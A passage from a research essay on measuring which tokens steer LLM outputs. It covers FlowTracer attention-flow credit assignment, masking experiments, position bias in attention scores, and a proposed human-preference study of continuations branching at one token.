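Suppose token A has a route of strength 0.6 to B and one of 0.2 to C. If $h$ is 0.1 for B and 0.9 for C, then $h(A)$ is 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24. After rescaling, B gets 25% of A's flow and C gets 75%, because the stronger route leads mostly to text that the answer doesn't use. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the question and records how much passes through each token. In mathematics solutions, much of the flow passed through punctuation, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names.

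Dong and colleagues did test this by intervention, but on groups of tokens. They cut off each of 500 solutions at a random point, hid 20% of the earlier tokens from the model's attention, and had the model regenerate the rest.

| Tokens hidden | Final answer changed | Answer changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% with the lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% with the highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |

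High-flow tokens therefore matter more as a group. But hiding a fifth of the text, including much of its punctuation, can confuse a model in ways that changing one comma wouldn't. The experiment also gives no figure for how often the output changes when it is regenerated with nothing hidden, so some of the changes may come from sampling alone. It doesn't show what would happen if the model had written a different token at one position.

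Dong and colleagues also used flow to assign credit, which raised average accuracy from 39.4% to 43.4% for Qwen3-8B with short answers. Extra credit for high-entropy tokens changed the averages of the 4B and 8B models by at most 1.1 points in either direction, so the benefit of selecting by entropy seems to depend on the model and the training method. With the 4B model, extra credit for structural tokens such as punctuation produced most of FlowTracer's gain. FlowTracer also requires a clearly marked final answer, which travel advice doesn't have.

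A separate test is a reason to check FlowTracer for an effect of position. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) replaced single words in prompts and measured how the probabilities of short answers changed. They compared these changes with several attention scores, including an older form of attention flow. For 383 of 384 prompts in Qwen3 models, that score ranked the tested words in exactly the order they appeared. Earlier tokens have more routes to the answer. In a 28-layer model, a token just before the answer position has 28 routes to it, while one 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷.

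Scoring only the strongest single route worked better, and those scores correlated with the effects of replacement at 0.52 to 0.68 on average. Jin and colleagues didn't test FlowTracer, which rescales the routes and uses a different network. But FlowTracer also adds up many routes, so it would be useful to compare its ranking with a ranking by position.

### Why a steering token need not be liked

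In the example about renting, "However" may decide which recommendation the chatbot gives, but a reader who dislikes the recommendation will probably mark the advice to buy rather than the word that led to it. Even a perfect measure of influence on later text would then differ from the reader's marks.

To separate a word's own appeal from that of the text it leads to, let $u(w,c)$ be the average rating of an answer with word $w$ and continuation $c$. If replacing $w$ with $w'$ also changes the continuation to $c'$, the total change in rating is

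$$u(w',c')-u(w,c)=\big[u(w',c)-u(w,c)\big]+\big[u(w',c')-u(w',c)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing only the word, and the second is the effect of the new continuation. Changing only "However" to "But" would hardly affect the rating, so the first bracket is close to zero. The second can still be large at the same position if the model instead writes "So" and recommends renting. For "Great question!", the first bracket may be large and the second close to zero, since removing the compliment could please a reader without changing the advice that follows. The split is meaningful only if both words fit the original continuation. For example, "Renting is cheaper now. So you should buy" would annoy readers because it makes no sense.

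Some math examples involve tokens that hardly anyone would have an opinion about. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reduced a small Llama model's tendency to choose frequent tokens. In one problem, the unmodified model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. The modified model wrote "invited" instead, included the host, and got the right answer. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't claim to have isolated the comma's effect.

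Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects that people wouldn't expect. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero.

However, connecting words don't always steer the text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives them as an example of high-entropy tokens that may contribute little to the conclusion. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how token probabilities shifted when a model received extra information about the answer. The largest shifts were mostly for words that are easy to replace, such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore". Many of the same words were among both the largest increases and the largest decreases, so the direction of a shift didn't single out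 words that support the right answer.

### Asking people to choose between branches

An experiment could test whether steering tokens matter to readers by asking them to compare continuations that branch at one token. A researcher would start with requests that have no single right answer and let a model write the opening of each reply. At selected positions, the model would write many continuations from each of two probable next tokens. Readers would then see one continuation from each branch, shown in random order after the same opening, and choose the one they prefer.

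Each comparison should use new continuations, because otherwise the result could depend on one unusually good or bad text instead of the token. Some pairs should come from the same branch, to show how much readers' choices vary when the token is the same. The researcher should also record length and formatting, because one token may simply lead to longer answers.

If readers choose the "However" branch 70% of the time, the token affects how much they like the answer. A 50% result could mean that the branches are equally good, or that half the readers strongly prefer one and half the other. In a story, for example, "hotel" and "spaceship" could lead to different plots and still divide readers evenly. Having each reader judge several pairs from the same fork would help distinguish indifference from opposing tastes.

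Measuring readers' preference at one fork to within five percentage points would take about 385 independent choices. Measuring 100 forks would take 38,500, although a statistical model that pools the forks could estimate the overall relationship with fewer. The researcher could then test whether forks that influence later text more also produce stronger preferences, and whether entropy predicts either influence or strength of preference. A second group of readers could compare versions in which only the word changes, to measure the appeal of the word itself.

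No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose between continuations that branch at a single token. The human evaluation in *BOW* (2025) is similar in some ways. Annotators read 150 unfinished texts, each with several plausible next words, and compared four models' reasoning about what should come next. Among other things, they chose which model's description best matched the continuation they expected. But they didn't read the continuations or choose between them, and the word a reader expects may not lead to the answer they would like best.
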